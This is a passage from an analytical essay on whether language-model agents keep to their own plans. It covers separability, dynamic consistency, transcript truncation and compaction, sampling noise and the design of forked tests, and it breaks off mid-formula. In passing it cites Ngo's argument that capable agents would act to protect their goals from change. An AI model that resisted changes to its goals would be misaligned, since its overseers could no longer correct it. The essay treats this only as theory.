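To get a usable standard of consistency back, we have to limit what value can depend on. The toy theorem limits it to final states, which johnswentworth defends as a description of agents that steer distant parts of the world. Rewards along the way can also be allowed, as long as there are long stretches without any, because consistency only has consequences in those stretches. A commenter objected that assuming values over outcomes assumes most of what a coherence theorem ought to prove. The reply was that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising something far away from itself. That seems right, but it means the theorem only shows that an agent's choices must fit together in a certain way if it is steering towards a distant end, not whether a particular language model is such an agent.

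Many sensible goals depend on more than the final state. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to determine whether this goal has been met, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Instructions to language-model agents are often like this too. An agent that asks before it makes a payment can leave the same bank balance as one that pays first and asks afterwards, but the user may care a great deal about the difference.

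Looking at momentary states instead of whole histories doesn't give us a clear standard either. Ngo describes a traveller who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go on to Berkeley, and 50 more to return to San Francisco. The traveller is back in the same city, but older and with new memories, so strictly speaking the trip ends in a new state. We ignore such differences when we judge people. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most of us would call that inconsistent, although you now remember having refused. Ngo argues that we ignore the memory because of our views about what matters, not because a theorem requires it.

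Axioms can make those views explicit. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use one that they call Memoryless. Write t·A for an event t followed by the lottery A. The axiom requires that

A is at least as good as B if and only if t·A is at least as good as t·B.

The axiom requires that putting the same event before two options does not change which one the agent prefers. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, it implies that some optimal policy ignores how the agent reached its current state, provided that the values of policies exist. If its choices reveal its preferences, the model with the pilot project violates this axiom, because it prefers stopping to continuing but reverses that preference when "paid 80, pilot failed" comes before both options.

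An agent that must reach a total of 100 also violates the axiom if the state leaves out the running total, even though the agent isn't confused. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar case, in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't produce this behaviour, but adding the earlier result to the state makes it possible. Whether an agent violates the axiom therefore depends on what the state includes, so one has to decide beforehand whether to include earlier rewards, and whether to include sunk costs.

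### Broome's demand for reasons

The philosopher John Broome thinks this decision requires judging what it is rational to care about. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, which breaks transitivity, the rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C.

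Maurice can remove the circle from his preferences by splitting one outcome into two, "staying at home" and "staying at home like a coward", and ranking the first best and the second worst. Filipović contrasts him with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each company when he sees it next to another. He can remove his circle the same way, by splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". If people may split outcomes however they like, no set of preferences breaks the rule against circular preferences.

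Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, one can allow every distinction between outcomes but require people to be indifferent where no such difference exists. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list isn't one for someone who only wants a return.

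Both versions conflict with a view, going back to David Hume, that no single preference is irrational by itself and only inconsistent combinations of preferences are. Broome argues that people who hold this view can't limit the splitting, so they must either accept any pattern of choice as rational or give up the view.

Defenders of Hume have tried to find the limit in the person's own attitudes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reports James Dreier's proposal that we ask Maurice about choices he could never face, such as whether he prefers "staying at home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. If he does, he cares about what he turned down. If he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, he is irrational.

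Mamou objects that a woman could make the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, but feels homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense, but she may never prefer home to the mountains, in which case she would fail Dreier's test. Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a description of the problem that already includes everything the person finds relevant. We need a separate theory to determine whether that description is right.

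Filipović finds all these proposals either too permissive or unjustified. He imagines a Maurice who would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. It is hard to tell whether this feeling is like cowardice or like Herb's feelings about Volkswagen without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is rational, which the test was meant to settle. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that rules such as transitivity hold in only some domains.

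For the company that runs the pilot, the domain is clear. It sent the agent to make money, so neither the 80 already spent nor the length of the transcript counts. For someone asking about the model's own standard, Mamou's answer is more useful, but most of the task remains, which is to find out what the model responds to. Dreier's test is unusually easy to run here, because a language model will answer a question about an impossible choice as readily as any other. But its answer is another output, produced from a different transcript, and may not reveal what drove the original choice.

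People on LessWrong have had a similar argument about whether preferences are over complete histories of the world. One side says they are, and that anything coarser is a convenient approximation. The other replies that nobody ever chooses between complete histories, and that a theory of such preferences would rule out almost nothing, because it would accept even an agent whose wishes changed wildly from moment to moment.

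An example about shirts shows that the first view can still have content. Someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday, which is perfectly reasonable. Now suppose that for weekdays they also prefer yellow to red and green to yellow. They hold a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, trade it for a yellow ticket, trade that for a green one, and pay a dollar to get the red ticket back. If they care only about which colour they wear on which day and how much money they have, they rank the resulting history below the one in which they made no trades. Cyclic preferences can therefore harm them even though their preferences are about histories. This conclusion depends on their caring only about colours and money, because someone who enjoyed the trading itself might think it worth a dollar.

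### A reversed plan involves only one history

All these disputes are about whether to treat two situations as the same, but a reversed plan involves only one situation. Suppose that before paying for the pilot, the agent prefers to stop if the pilot fails. It pays, the pilot fails, and it continues. The agent's plan was for the history "paid 80, pilot failed", and it made its choice after that same history. Any detail we add to the history, even the number of characters in the transcript, applies both to the situation the agent planned for and to the one it reached.

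Treating the whole transcript as the state resolves a failure of separability, which involves two histories, h and h′, by counting them as different states. This doesn't help with a failure of dynamic consistency, because that involves only h.

Bowling and colleagues state an axiom close to this idea, which they call Sequential Consistency. Let C be a lottery over histories in which h may or may not occur. Write C[h → A] for the same lottery with everything that follows h replaced by A. The axiom requires that

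h·A ≻ h·B if and only if C[h → A] ≻ C[h → B],

where "≻" means "is better than". On the left, h has certainly happened. On the right, it is only something that might happen. Whichever continuation is better for the agent's goals in one case must be better in the other.

They illustrate a violation with someone who would rather have 110 dollars in 101 days than 100 dollars in 100 days, but who takes the 100 dollars on day 100. In their framework, the passing of time means that part of the history becomes certain. The person can't justify the switch by saying that "after 100 days" differs from "today", because the original preference was already about what to do after 100 days.

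The axiom follows from independence. If C reaches h with probability p, and E is whatever happens otherwise, the right-hand side compares

p(h·A) + (1 − p)E with p(h·B) + (1 − p)E.

Independence requires these to come in the same order as h·A and h·B.

Because h appears on both sides, the axiom allows an agent's preferences to depend on what has already happened. Suppose an agent assigns a utility to every complete history and maximises expected utility. It might assign a high utility to histories in which it follows a failed pilot with a second attempt, and a low one to histories in which it makes the same bet without a failed pilot beforehand. Like the model, it would continue after the failure and decline in a fresh context. It would also have planned from the outset to continue if the pilot failed, and it would carry out every plan it made. It is therefore dynamically consistent, although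 it would be a bad choice for a company that wanted to make money.

The axiom is stricter about things that might have happened but didn't. If h is "passed the draw", the agent with common-ratio preferences ranks the gamble higher when h is merely possible and the sure 3,000 higher when h is certain. It therefore violates Sequential Consistency, even if it is resolute and always gambles as planned. Bowling and colleagues think the axiom is much harder to reject than independence, but anyone persuaded by Machina that a past risk can still count will reject both for the same reason. A narrower requirement still applies for everyone, that the agent's choice after h should match what it earlier preferred to do after h, however it arrives at either.

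Ordinary instructions can lead an agent to break this rule. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of the form "maximise one thing while keeping the average of another within a limit" violate their axiom. Suppose a company tells a delivery agent to earn as much as it can while keeping the overall chance of an accident no higher than 5%. A coin toss decides the next job. On tails, there is no risk. On heads, the agent can take a fast road that earns 100 with an 8% chance of an accident, or a slow road that earns 60 with none. Before the toss, a plan to take the fast road on heads has an overall risk of 4%, which is within the limit. After heads comes up, the risk on the fast road is 8%, so an agent that applies the limit afresh takes the slow road and breaks its plan. To keep the plan, it has to keep including the risk-free tails outcome in its calculation, even though that outcome didn't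 happen. The company's instruction doesn't specify whether to calculate the risk from before the toss or after it.

An agent whose past is text can still answer the charge of inconsistency in two ways. One is that stating a plan changes the transcript. If someone asks the model in advance what it will do after a failure, the history it later reaches will include its answer, which the history it planned for did not. This is a fair objection to a careless test, but the person asking can specify a history that includes the answer.

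The other way to avoid the inconsistency is to deny that the earlier answer expressed a preference. The reward R from the triviality proof can give the model 1 for writing "I will stop" and another 1 for continuing later, so that the two actions together are optimal. The announcement is then worth writing for its own sake and has no bearing on what follows. On this reading, the model never had a plan to reverse. But then nobody can use what a model writes about its future choices as evidence of what it wants.

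### Could the agent simply have changed its mind?

A defender who accepts that the agent had a plan can still say that its preferences changed. On this view, a preference is always relative to a transcript. Given the transcript before the pilot, the agent prefers to stop after a failure, and given the transcript after the failure, it prefers to continue. These are different rankings, and each can be internally consistent. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and that blackmail or brain damage could change a person's.

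Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays hasn't changed their taste when Monday comes, because on Saturday they already wanted to wear red on Monday. In the same way, an agent that always wanted to make a second attempt after a failure has one fixed ranking that takes the past into account. Appealing to a change of taste matters only when the earlier preference about Monday, or about the failed pilot, was the opposite of the later one.

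In that case, the defender has conceded the inconsistency, because a change of taste is one of the standard ways to lose dynamic consistency. Hammond's drug user also has a clear ranking of the options after becoming addicted. The defender can still reasonably deny that the agent was irrational at either moment, but that doesn't make the whole sequence of choices consistent.

The best argument for letting the past affect an agent's choices is that it helps the agent keep its plans. But Machina's agent keeps its plan only because its ranking of whole lotteries stays fixed. If the ranking can change with each new transcript, the agent may abandon its plan even though it takes the past into account.

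The damage is greater for a language-model agent than for most people. People's tastes usually change slowly and for causes we can recognise, but an agent's transcript changes at every step. If preferences belong to transcripts, they could change just as often. The agent that pays 80 for the pilot would then be spending money on behalf of a later chooser whose aims may differ from its own, and it would have reason to pay for a way to bind that chooser. Anyone relying on the agent could infer little about its preferences at step ten from its preferences at step one. We also couldn't say that the agent acts on its own preferences without specifying which transcript they belonged to.

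Ngo expects very capable agents to avoid most such changes, because the better an agent is at achieving its goals, the more it loses if they change. This is some reason to expect stable goals from an agent that can protect them, but much less reason to expect them from a model whose preferences can shift when someone else adds text to its transcript.

Calling something a change of taste also doesn't settle what it would have been rational to do. A person who knows their values will change still has to decide how much weight to give the later ones. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats this as a problem of aggregating a person's different selves. Before the pilot, the agent has the same problem if it can foresee that a failure will make it want to continue.

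Broome's worry applies here too. If any difference between two transcripts can count as the cause of a new taste, then every reversal is a change of taste and no agent ever breaks a plan through error. Some limits seem easy to draw. Reading that the user has cancelled the project is a good reason to want something different. If a model that had planned to stop continues because of an extra blank line, it has no such reason, and its reversal is a malfunction rather than a change of mind.

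## Is the transcript really the agent's whole state?

Treating the transcript as the state assumes that it holds everything the agent has seen and done, and everything its next choice depends on. This is nearly true in the simple loop where software appends each result to a growing text, but often not for agents that run for a long time. Software shortens their transcripts, some of their reasoning never reaches later steps, and many effects of their actions never appear in the text.

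### How the text and the history come apart

An agent's history is everything it has observed and done, in order, but its transcript can contain much less. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its Claude models can read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. The server rejects longer input, so somebody has to shorten it. The simplest method is a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text arrives. Anthropic says chat interfaces such as claude.ai can work this way.

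Other methods remove text from the middle. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that clears the oldest tool results once the input passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. The server keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each older result with a placeholder. It does this before the model reads the request, so the developer's own copy stays complete. A researcher who studies that copy will therefore see tool results that the model no longer had.

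The server can also replace older turns with a summary that the model writes, a process developers call compaction. One set of default instructions that Anthropic publishes lists what the summary should include, such as decisions and the reasons for them, approaches that failed, and promises made to the user. A plan to stop if the pilot fails could well survive under those instructions, but they don't specifically mention the odds of a gamble that the agent has already come through. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends custom instructions when the default summary drops something a later turn needs. With OpenAI's version, an outsider can't check what survived, because the server returns an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read. Researchers can meet the same problem in their own experiments, because Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's software for testing models,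 also offers compaction as an option. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the default trigger as 90% of the context window.

Some agents keep their history in an external store and read only selected parts of it. *Organize then Retrieve* (Hsu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that files its raw history in folders. A second, smaller model searches the folders and selects passages, and the main model reads only those, the task and the latest observation. The line "paid 80, pilot failed" could be in the store and still not affect the next choice, because the smaller model didn't select it.

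The last gap concerns reasoning. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers differ on whether later turns should include it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, shows the reasoning being discarded after each turn. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that, since GPT-5.6, the default has been to keep the reasoning from all turns. Similarly, Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning that its older ones stripped out.

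Even the newer models can lose earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some models can't read the reasoning of others. If a conversation moves to such a model, the server silently leaves the reasoning out. Automatic routing can cause this move without any instruction from the developer's code. Suppose an agent decides in its reasoning to stop if the pilot fails, but writes only "Starting the pilot" in its answer. If the conversation then moves to a model that can't read that reasoning, the new model has no record of the plan to stop.

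The model can also read more than the developer sees. Anthropic shows developers at most a summary of the model's reasoning. On some Claude models, the server adds a line after each tool call giving the number of tokens left. The developer never sends this line, and the number depends on how long the past interaction was.

### The same text can lead to different choices

A complete transcript still wouldn't determine what the agent does, because the software draws the model's output at random. For a model that reasons first, the draw has two stages. If C is the transcript, r a piece of reasoning and a an action, then

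P(a | C) = Σ_r P(r | C) × P(a | C, r).

Suppose that after the failed pilot, the model writes at length about the lost 80 in 60% of runs, and then continues 90% of the time. In the other 40% of runs it doesn't mention the 80, and it continues 20% of the time. Overall it continues in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of runs. But the model writes its reasoning before it chooses, and that reasoning is then part of what it reads. Two runs that start from the same transcript can therefore be in different decision states when the model chooses.

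Developers can't always switch the randomness off. For example, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are, from requests to its GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on.

Some software lets a developer always select the most probable token, but small numerical differences can still change the output. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's probabilities come from an enormous number of such sums. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is more probable, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. So with the weights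 and settings fixed, the transcript determines at most a probability distribution over actions, and only up to small numerical errors.

### What the text never contained

Bank balances, files and other people's memories are outside the transcript. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that use websites, uses separate symbols for the environment's state and the agent's history. The state, s, includes whatever the website has stored, while the history, H, contains only the agent's observations and actions. Deleting "paid 80" from a transcript changes what the agent reads but doesn't put 80 back in the account.

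People respond to the whole past, even the parts the agent can't read. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot "yes". The user remembers the question, but if it has dropped out of the chatbot's text, the chatbot can't know what the user agreed to.

The transcript can therefore leave out part of the payoff-relevant state and also include details that are irrelevant to it. For example, it can omit the balance that determines whether the agent can afford a second attempt, while including blank lines that have no effect on the payoff.

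### When does a shorter state lose nothing?

Kar and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't keep its whole history but updates a state one step at a time. In the simplest case, where the update involves no chance,

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), and a_t ~ π( · | s_t).

Here s_t is the agent's state at step t, a_{t−1} its previous action, o_t the new observation, φ the rule that updates the state, and π the rule that gives the probability of each action. For a sliding window, φ adds the newest turn and deletes the oldest. For a summary, φ is partly random, because the model can summarise the same turns differently from run to run. Kar and colleagues' definition allows for this randomness.

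If φ stores the full history, the agent can imitate any policy that uses it. If φ stores less, some histories lead to the same state, and the agent must use the same action probabilities after all of them. This does no harm as long as one action is best after all of those histories. The controller that needs a total of 100 does worse if its state doesn't distinguish a first round of 40 from one of 60, but recording only which of the two it got is enough for it to do as well as it would with the full history.

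The state must also keep what later choices will need, because φ can't recover information it has already dropped. Suppose an agent reads a discount code at step 2 and can use it only at step 9. The code doesn't affect the best action at step 3, so a state that kept only what step 3 requires would lose it.

What the agent can safely forget depends on the standard of value. If the standard is expected money, the agent can forget the 80, provided it knows what it can still afford. But an agent like Machina's has to remember the odds of past risks.

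### Replacing the history with a short state

In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) tested how much of its history a real agent needs. They first gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna its full history and recorded how often it completed its tasks. They then gave the same model only a short state, which a small Python program updated after every step. The model never saw the earlier text, so any mistake in the state could affect the rest of the run.

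The researchers searched for a good program by having a language model propose changes, compare failed runs with runs that had used the full history, and repair what was missing. A program was acceptable if the agent kept at least 90% of its original success rate on the training tasks while reading less text than it did with the simple history-keeping program that the search started from. The researchers repeated the search for each of ten kinds of task. Six came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and four from ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments.

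They tested the finished programs on 254 new tasks, three times each. The agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the short state and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.8 percentage points to a gain of 5.3, so any overall loss from using the short state is probably small. When the researchers instead gave the agent only its most recent turns, totaling about as much text as the short state, it succeeded 71.9% of the time.

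| Kind of task | Full history | Short state | Recent turns only | Text saved by the short state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object and put it somewhere | 99.3% | 95.7% | 70.2% | 71% |
| Heat an object, then put it somewhere | 77.8% | 85.2% | 60.5% | 69% |
| Classify living things | 43.8% | 45.8% | 41.7% | 57% |
| Find and place two objects | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 7% |

For finding and placing one object, the recent-turns version kept just two steps. The program kept the agent's location, what it was holding and which places it had searched, which a two-step window soon loses. For placing two objects and for an experiment on forces, the search found nothing better than a list of the last 40 steps. Runs of the forces experiment lasted at most 40 steps, so the "short" state contained the whole history. The program shortened the text most on much longer tasks. In a simulated maze of rooms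 with a limit of 576 steps, it cut the text by 95%, with no statistically significant change in success.

Scores in the forces experiment also varied a lot by chance. With its full history, the same agent solved 5, 11 and 7 of the same 12 tasks in three runs. Results for a single kind of task, some with only 12 test cases, are therefore weak evidence of whether a short state is better or worse.

Chittepu and colleagues then hid parts of the state. In one chore, the agent has to clean an object and put it away. When they hid the record of which objects were already clean, the success rate fell from 73% to 4%. The agent could not distinguish holding a dirty plate from holding a clean one, so it kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

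The study measures success, which is a weaker test than whether the agent makes the same choices. The paper sets out the relationship mathematically. Let J be the probability of success. At each step, compare the action probabilities the model has with the full history and with the short state, and take the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. Let B be the sum of the average differences over all steps. Then

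| J(full history) − J(short state) | ≤ B.

If the action probabilities differ by an average of 0.01 at each of 20 steps, the success rates can differ by at most 0.2. But similar success rates don't imply similar action probabilities. An agent that searches the left cupboard first with one text and the right cupboard first with the other may succeed equally often. So the study shows that a short state can hold what these tasks require, but not that the omitted text had no influence on the model.

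### When two pasts become one text

The redescription in terms of whole transcripts worked because different pasts never led to the same transcript. If the software shortens the transcript, for example by keeping only the last two turns, different pasts can lead to the same shortened transcript. A turn here is a message to the agent and the agent's reply.

1. In one case, the first turn records that the agent paid 80 and the pilot failed. In the other, it records that the agent read a list of projects and paid nothing.
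2. In both cases, the second message offers a 30% chance of 50 for 20. The first turn is still in the window, so the agent can choose differently. It accepts after the failed pilot and declines after reading the list.
3. The third message is "Your choice is on record." The first turn now drops out.

With a full transcript, there are four possible texts, one for each combination of past and choice, and each can have its own value. With the window, there are only two, "offer, accepted" and "offer, declined", and the agent could have reached each from either past. The theorem about merging paths implies that both choices can be right only if the two texts have the same value. Accepting is worth 5 less in expected money, so the agent made a mistake after the failed pilot.

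The defence began from the fact that the model received two different texts, but from the third turn on it receives the same text in both cases. A defender can reply that value depends on the full history, including the part that has dropped out. Some reward over full histories will still fit the agent's choices, as one does for any deterministic policy, and people can care about things they no longer remember, such as whether they kept a promise. But the defender now needs some other reason to think that the difference matters to the model.

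If two pasts look the same in the context window by the time of the choice, the model can't treat them differently. With one unrelated turn added before the offer, the agent accepts with the same probability whether or not it paid for a pilot. That suits a company that wants the agent to ignore sunk costs, but it can make an agent break its plans. For example, the agent with common-ratio preferences has a plan that depends on the odds of the draw. Suppose it learns those odds in the first turn, passes the draw in the second, and chooses between the money and the gamble in the third. By then the odds are no longer in the window, so it can't reliably carry out a plan to gamble if the chance of passing was 25% and take the money if it was 90%. The window makes the agent separable with respect to the missing part of the past, whatever its preferences.

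A sliding window or placeholders can easily make different pasts merge exactly. For example, the same notice that the server has removed a tool result can replace a balance of 500 or 420. Summaries seldom match word for word, so the reader again has to decide which differences in wording matter. Merged pasts can also separate again if the agent checks its balance or opens a file that records the payment.

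An agent that cares only about expected money can lose a written plan and still follow it, as long as its transcript contains everything that affects the value of its remaining options. It can work out the best choice again and get the same answer. A resolute agent can't do this, because its plan depends on risks that are already over. It has the best reason to take the past into account, and a shortened transcript harms it most.

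## How could one test whether a model keeps to its own plans?

We don't know what the model in the pilot project would have chosen before it paid the 80, but a tester can ask it beforehand what should happen if the pilot fails. Together with the model's choice after the failure and its choice in a fresh context, this gives three answers about the same offer, paying 20 for a 30% chance of 50.

Dynamic consistency requires the model's choice after the failure to match its plan, and separability requires that choice to match the one it makes in the fresh context.

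| Plan in case of failure | Choice after the failed pilot | Choice in a fresh context | What the agent breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Stop | Neither condition |
| Continue | Continue | Stop | Separability only |
| Continue | Stop | Stop | Dynamic consistency only |
| Stop | Continue | Stop | Both conditions |

Swapping "stop" and "continue" throughout gives the other four patterns, with the same verdicts.

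A resolute agent can plan to continue after a failure and then do so, even if it would stop with no past ("continue, continue, stop"). A myopic agent can make the same plan but stop when the failure comes, as it would with no past ("continue, stop, stop"). An agent that answers "stop, continue, stop" is harder to defend. It continues after a failure even though it planned to stop and would stop with no past, and counting the transcript as the state doesn't excuse that reversal.

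Comparing only the plan with the fresh answer saves effort, but it detects only an agent that breaks exactly one condition. When the agent breaks both, which is the worst case, the plan and the fresh answer agree.

The tester should ask the agent what it wants to happen, and have the software carry out the answer. A sophisticated agent plans only what it expects itself to do, so if the tester asks what it *will* do, it may give a forecast, which can match its later choice even if it would have preferred something else. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters for people. Its experiments offered 2,621 participants a long series of fair gambles that they could leave at any time. When people set binding limits in advance, over 80% of their plans allowed smaller losses than gains. People who decided as they went along were instead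 more likely to stop after winning than after losing. People whose limits weren't binding accepted the first gamble as readily as those with binding limits, but most of them later departed from their limits.

### The same test on people

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) collected all three answers from 157 people. The experiment relies on ambiguity aversion, a common dislike of bets with unknown odds.

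A bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The even cards had the same mix. Participants bet on the colour of a card to be drawn, and could choose one colour in case it was odd and another in case it was even. They won 10 euros if the colour was right. If there are M odd blue cards, there are 67 − M even yellow ones, so someone who bets on blue for odd and yellow for even wins with M + (67 − M) = 67 cards, whatever M is. Betting on red both times wins with 66.

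Participants then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. If it was odd, a bet on red wins with 33 cards in 100, while a bet on blue wins with an unknown number. Someone who dislikes unknown odds prefers red, but switching to it breaks the plan. Staying with blue means giving weight to the even yellow cards, which can no longer win. For the choice with no earlier plan, the experimenters used a separate bag of 100 cards with 33 red ones and the same uncertainty about the rest.

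Overall, 66% of participants were dynamically consistent and 73% satisfied separability. The two groups that matter most behaved differently:

| Participants | Number | Broke dynamic consistency | Broke separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked unknown odds | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| Neutral about unknown odds | 66 | 21% | 21% |

Of the 22 people who disliked unknown odds and had planned one of the mixed bets, 17 switched to red after learning whether the card was odd or even, and only 4 kept to their plan.

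The figure of 66% overstates how consistent the participants were. It includes many of the 43 people who bet on red for both odd and even cards, a plan that is slightly worse than the mixed bet but easy to keep, because nothing they learned later gave them a reason to change it. If these people don't count as consistent, the figure falls to 39%. A test on a language model has the same weakness if the plan and the fresh choice never differ. Both a model that always maximises expected money and one that declines every gamble will answer "stop" three times. The tester should therefore vary the price of the second attempt until the model is close to undecided.

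Bleichrodt and colleagues asked each question only once, so their results can't show how often people would have changed their answers if asked the same question again. Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000), in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, had solved this problem by asking each question twice. Their participants paid a cent at a time to move through a series of chance events, with a 50% chance overall of reaching the last node. There they could take 50 cents or a coin flip between winning $1.20 and having to do a batch of tedious arithmetic. Participants planned this choice at the start of one round, made it on reaching the last node in another, and also faced it on its own, without the chance events.

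| Pair of answers | Differed, Purdue students | Differed, Indiana students |
|---|---|---|
| Same plan, asked twice | 23% | 31% |
| Same choice on arrival, asked twice | 18% | 28% |
| Same isolated choice, asked twice | 26% | 32% |
| Plan and choice on arrival | 31% | 45% |
| Choice on arrival and isolated choice | 23% | 32% |

When people were asked an identical question again, they changed their answer between 18% and 32% of the time. Their choices on arrival differed from their isolated choices about as often, so there is little sign that they violated separability. Their plans differed from their choices on arrival more often than this inconsistency alone would explain. Without the repeated questions, a reader might have taken the 23% and 32% in the last row as evidence against separability.

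### Keeping the plan out of the choice

In another version of the experiment, Busemeyer and colleagues asked for the plan and the final choice in the same round. The Purdue students departed from their plans 23% of the time, barely more than the 22% rate at which they changed their answer when asked for the plan twice. The researchers suggest that people could more easily remember what they had said.

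A language model's earlier plan stays in the transcript, so the model doesn't have to remember it. If the tester asks for a plan and then continues the same conversation, the test measures whether the model follows its written plan, not whether it would have made the same choices without it.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how large this effect can be. They gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours, such as whether the model intended to take risks in a card game, and then the matching tasks. In one arm, the task followed in the same conversation. In the other, it came in a new conversation with the same settings but no record of the questionnaire. They varied the settings and instructions to get about 54 pairs of answers for each model and task, and then calculated the correlation between the questionnaire answers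 and the task answers. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the task on giving in to others' opinions, the relationship between stated intentions and behaviour disappeared when the model could no longer see its questionnaire answers. Stated intentions were fairly similar in the two conditions, with a correlation of 0.59, but behaviour was not (−0.02). So in this task, having the questionnaire in the transcript changed what the models did. When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relationship across separate conversations.

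These correlations don't measure dynamic consistency. A model that always turns over ten more cards than it intended would have a perfect correlation and would break its plan every time. Nor did the tasks contain anything like a failed pilot between the intention and the choice. The study does show why the two questions need separate forks, copies of one transcript that continue independently:

1. The tester prepares a transcript C that describes the project and stops just before the payment.
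2. In one fork, the tester adds a question to C: if the pilot fails, should the software make the second attempt?
3. In another fork, the tester adds the payment and the failure to C and asks whether the software should make the second attempt.
4. In a fresh context, the tester gives only the terms of the second attempt and asks the same question.

C has to be identical in both forks, including any reasoning the model has already written. If the model reasoned its way to a plan before paying and only one fork keeps that reasoning, the forks have different histories. In a third fork, the tester can ask for the plan, leave the answer in the transcript and then report the failure. Comparing this fork with the one where the tester didn't ask for a plan shows how much stating a plan affects the model.

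The three questions must also be worded the same way, except where the design deliberately varies them. For example, a transcript might list 10 previous attempts, 3 of them successful, while the fresh question states a 30% chance. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that conversational models choose differently when they see past outcomes instead of stated odds, and that the difference grows as the list gets shorter. The choices of models trained to reason before answering changed less between formats. A tester who mixed the two formats could mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the failed pilot.

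There is no standard correction for wording. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, risky-sounding words had opposite effects on different models. The tester therefore has to paraphrase each question several ways for each model and check that the gap between forks is larger than the gap between paraphrases. The order of the options can matter too. *EconEvals* (2025), which asks models to choose between money now and more money later, repeats each question 20 times and reverses the order in half the repetitions.

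### When random choice looks like a reversal

Suppose a model continues with probability p in all three situations, so that neither the past nor the plan makes any difference. If the tester runs each situation once, the model has a p(1 − p) chance of appearing to break only separability, the same chance of appearing to break only dynamic consistency, and the same chance of appearing to break both. With p = 0.7, each chance is 21%, so 63% of such tests would show a violation even though the model has none.

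Even a fairly stable model has this problem. *DelegationBench* ran ten models on each scenario five times. The models made the same decision all five times in only about 80% of cases, even on scenarios where the human annotators all agreed.

A tester can run each situation many times and compare how often the model continues. If it continues about half the time, chance alone can produce a gap of 30 percentage points between two situations with 20 runs each. With 200 runs each, chance is unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 10 points.

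However, a real difference between two rates doesn't prove that the model's preference changed. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) discusses this problem for the common ratio effect. Suppose an agent values each option by its expected utility plus a random error. When the experimenter divides every chance of winning by four, the difference in expected utility also shrinks to a quarter, but the errors stay the same size. The errors then determine more of the choices, so the agent picks each option closer to half the time. Comparing the two rates would show a common ratio effect even though the agent follows expected utility theory apart from its errors.

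The pilot has the same structure. Continuing is worse by 5 after a failure, but planning to continue is worse by only 2.5 before the pilot. Suppose the probability of continuing is

1 / (1 + e^(d/5)),
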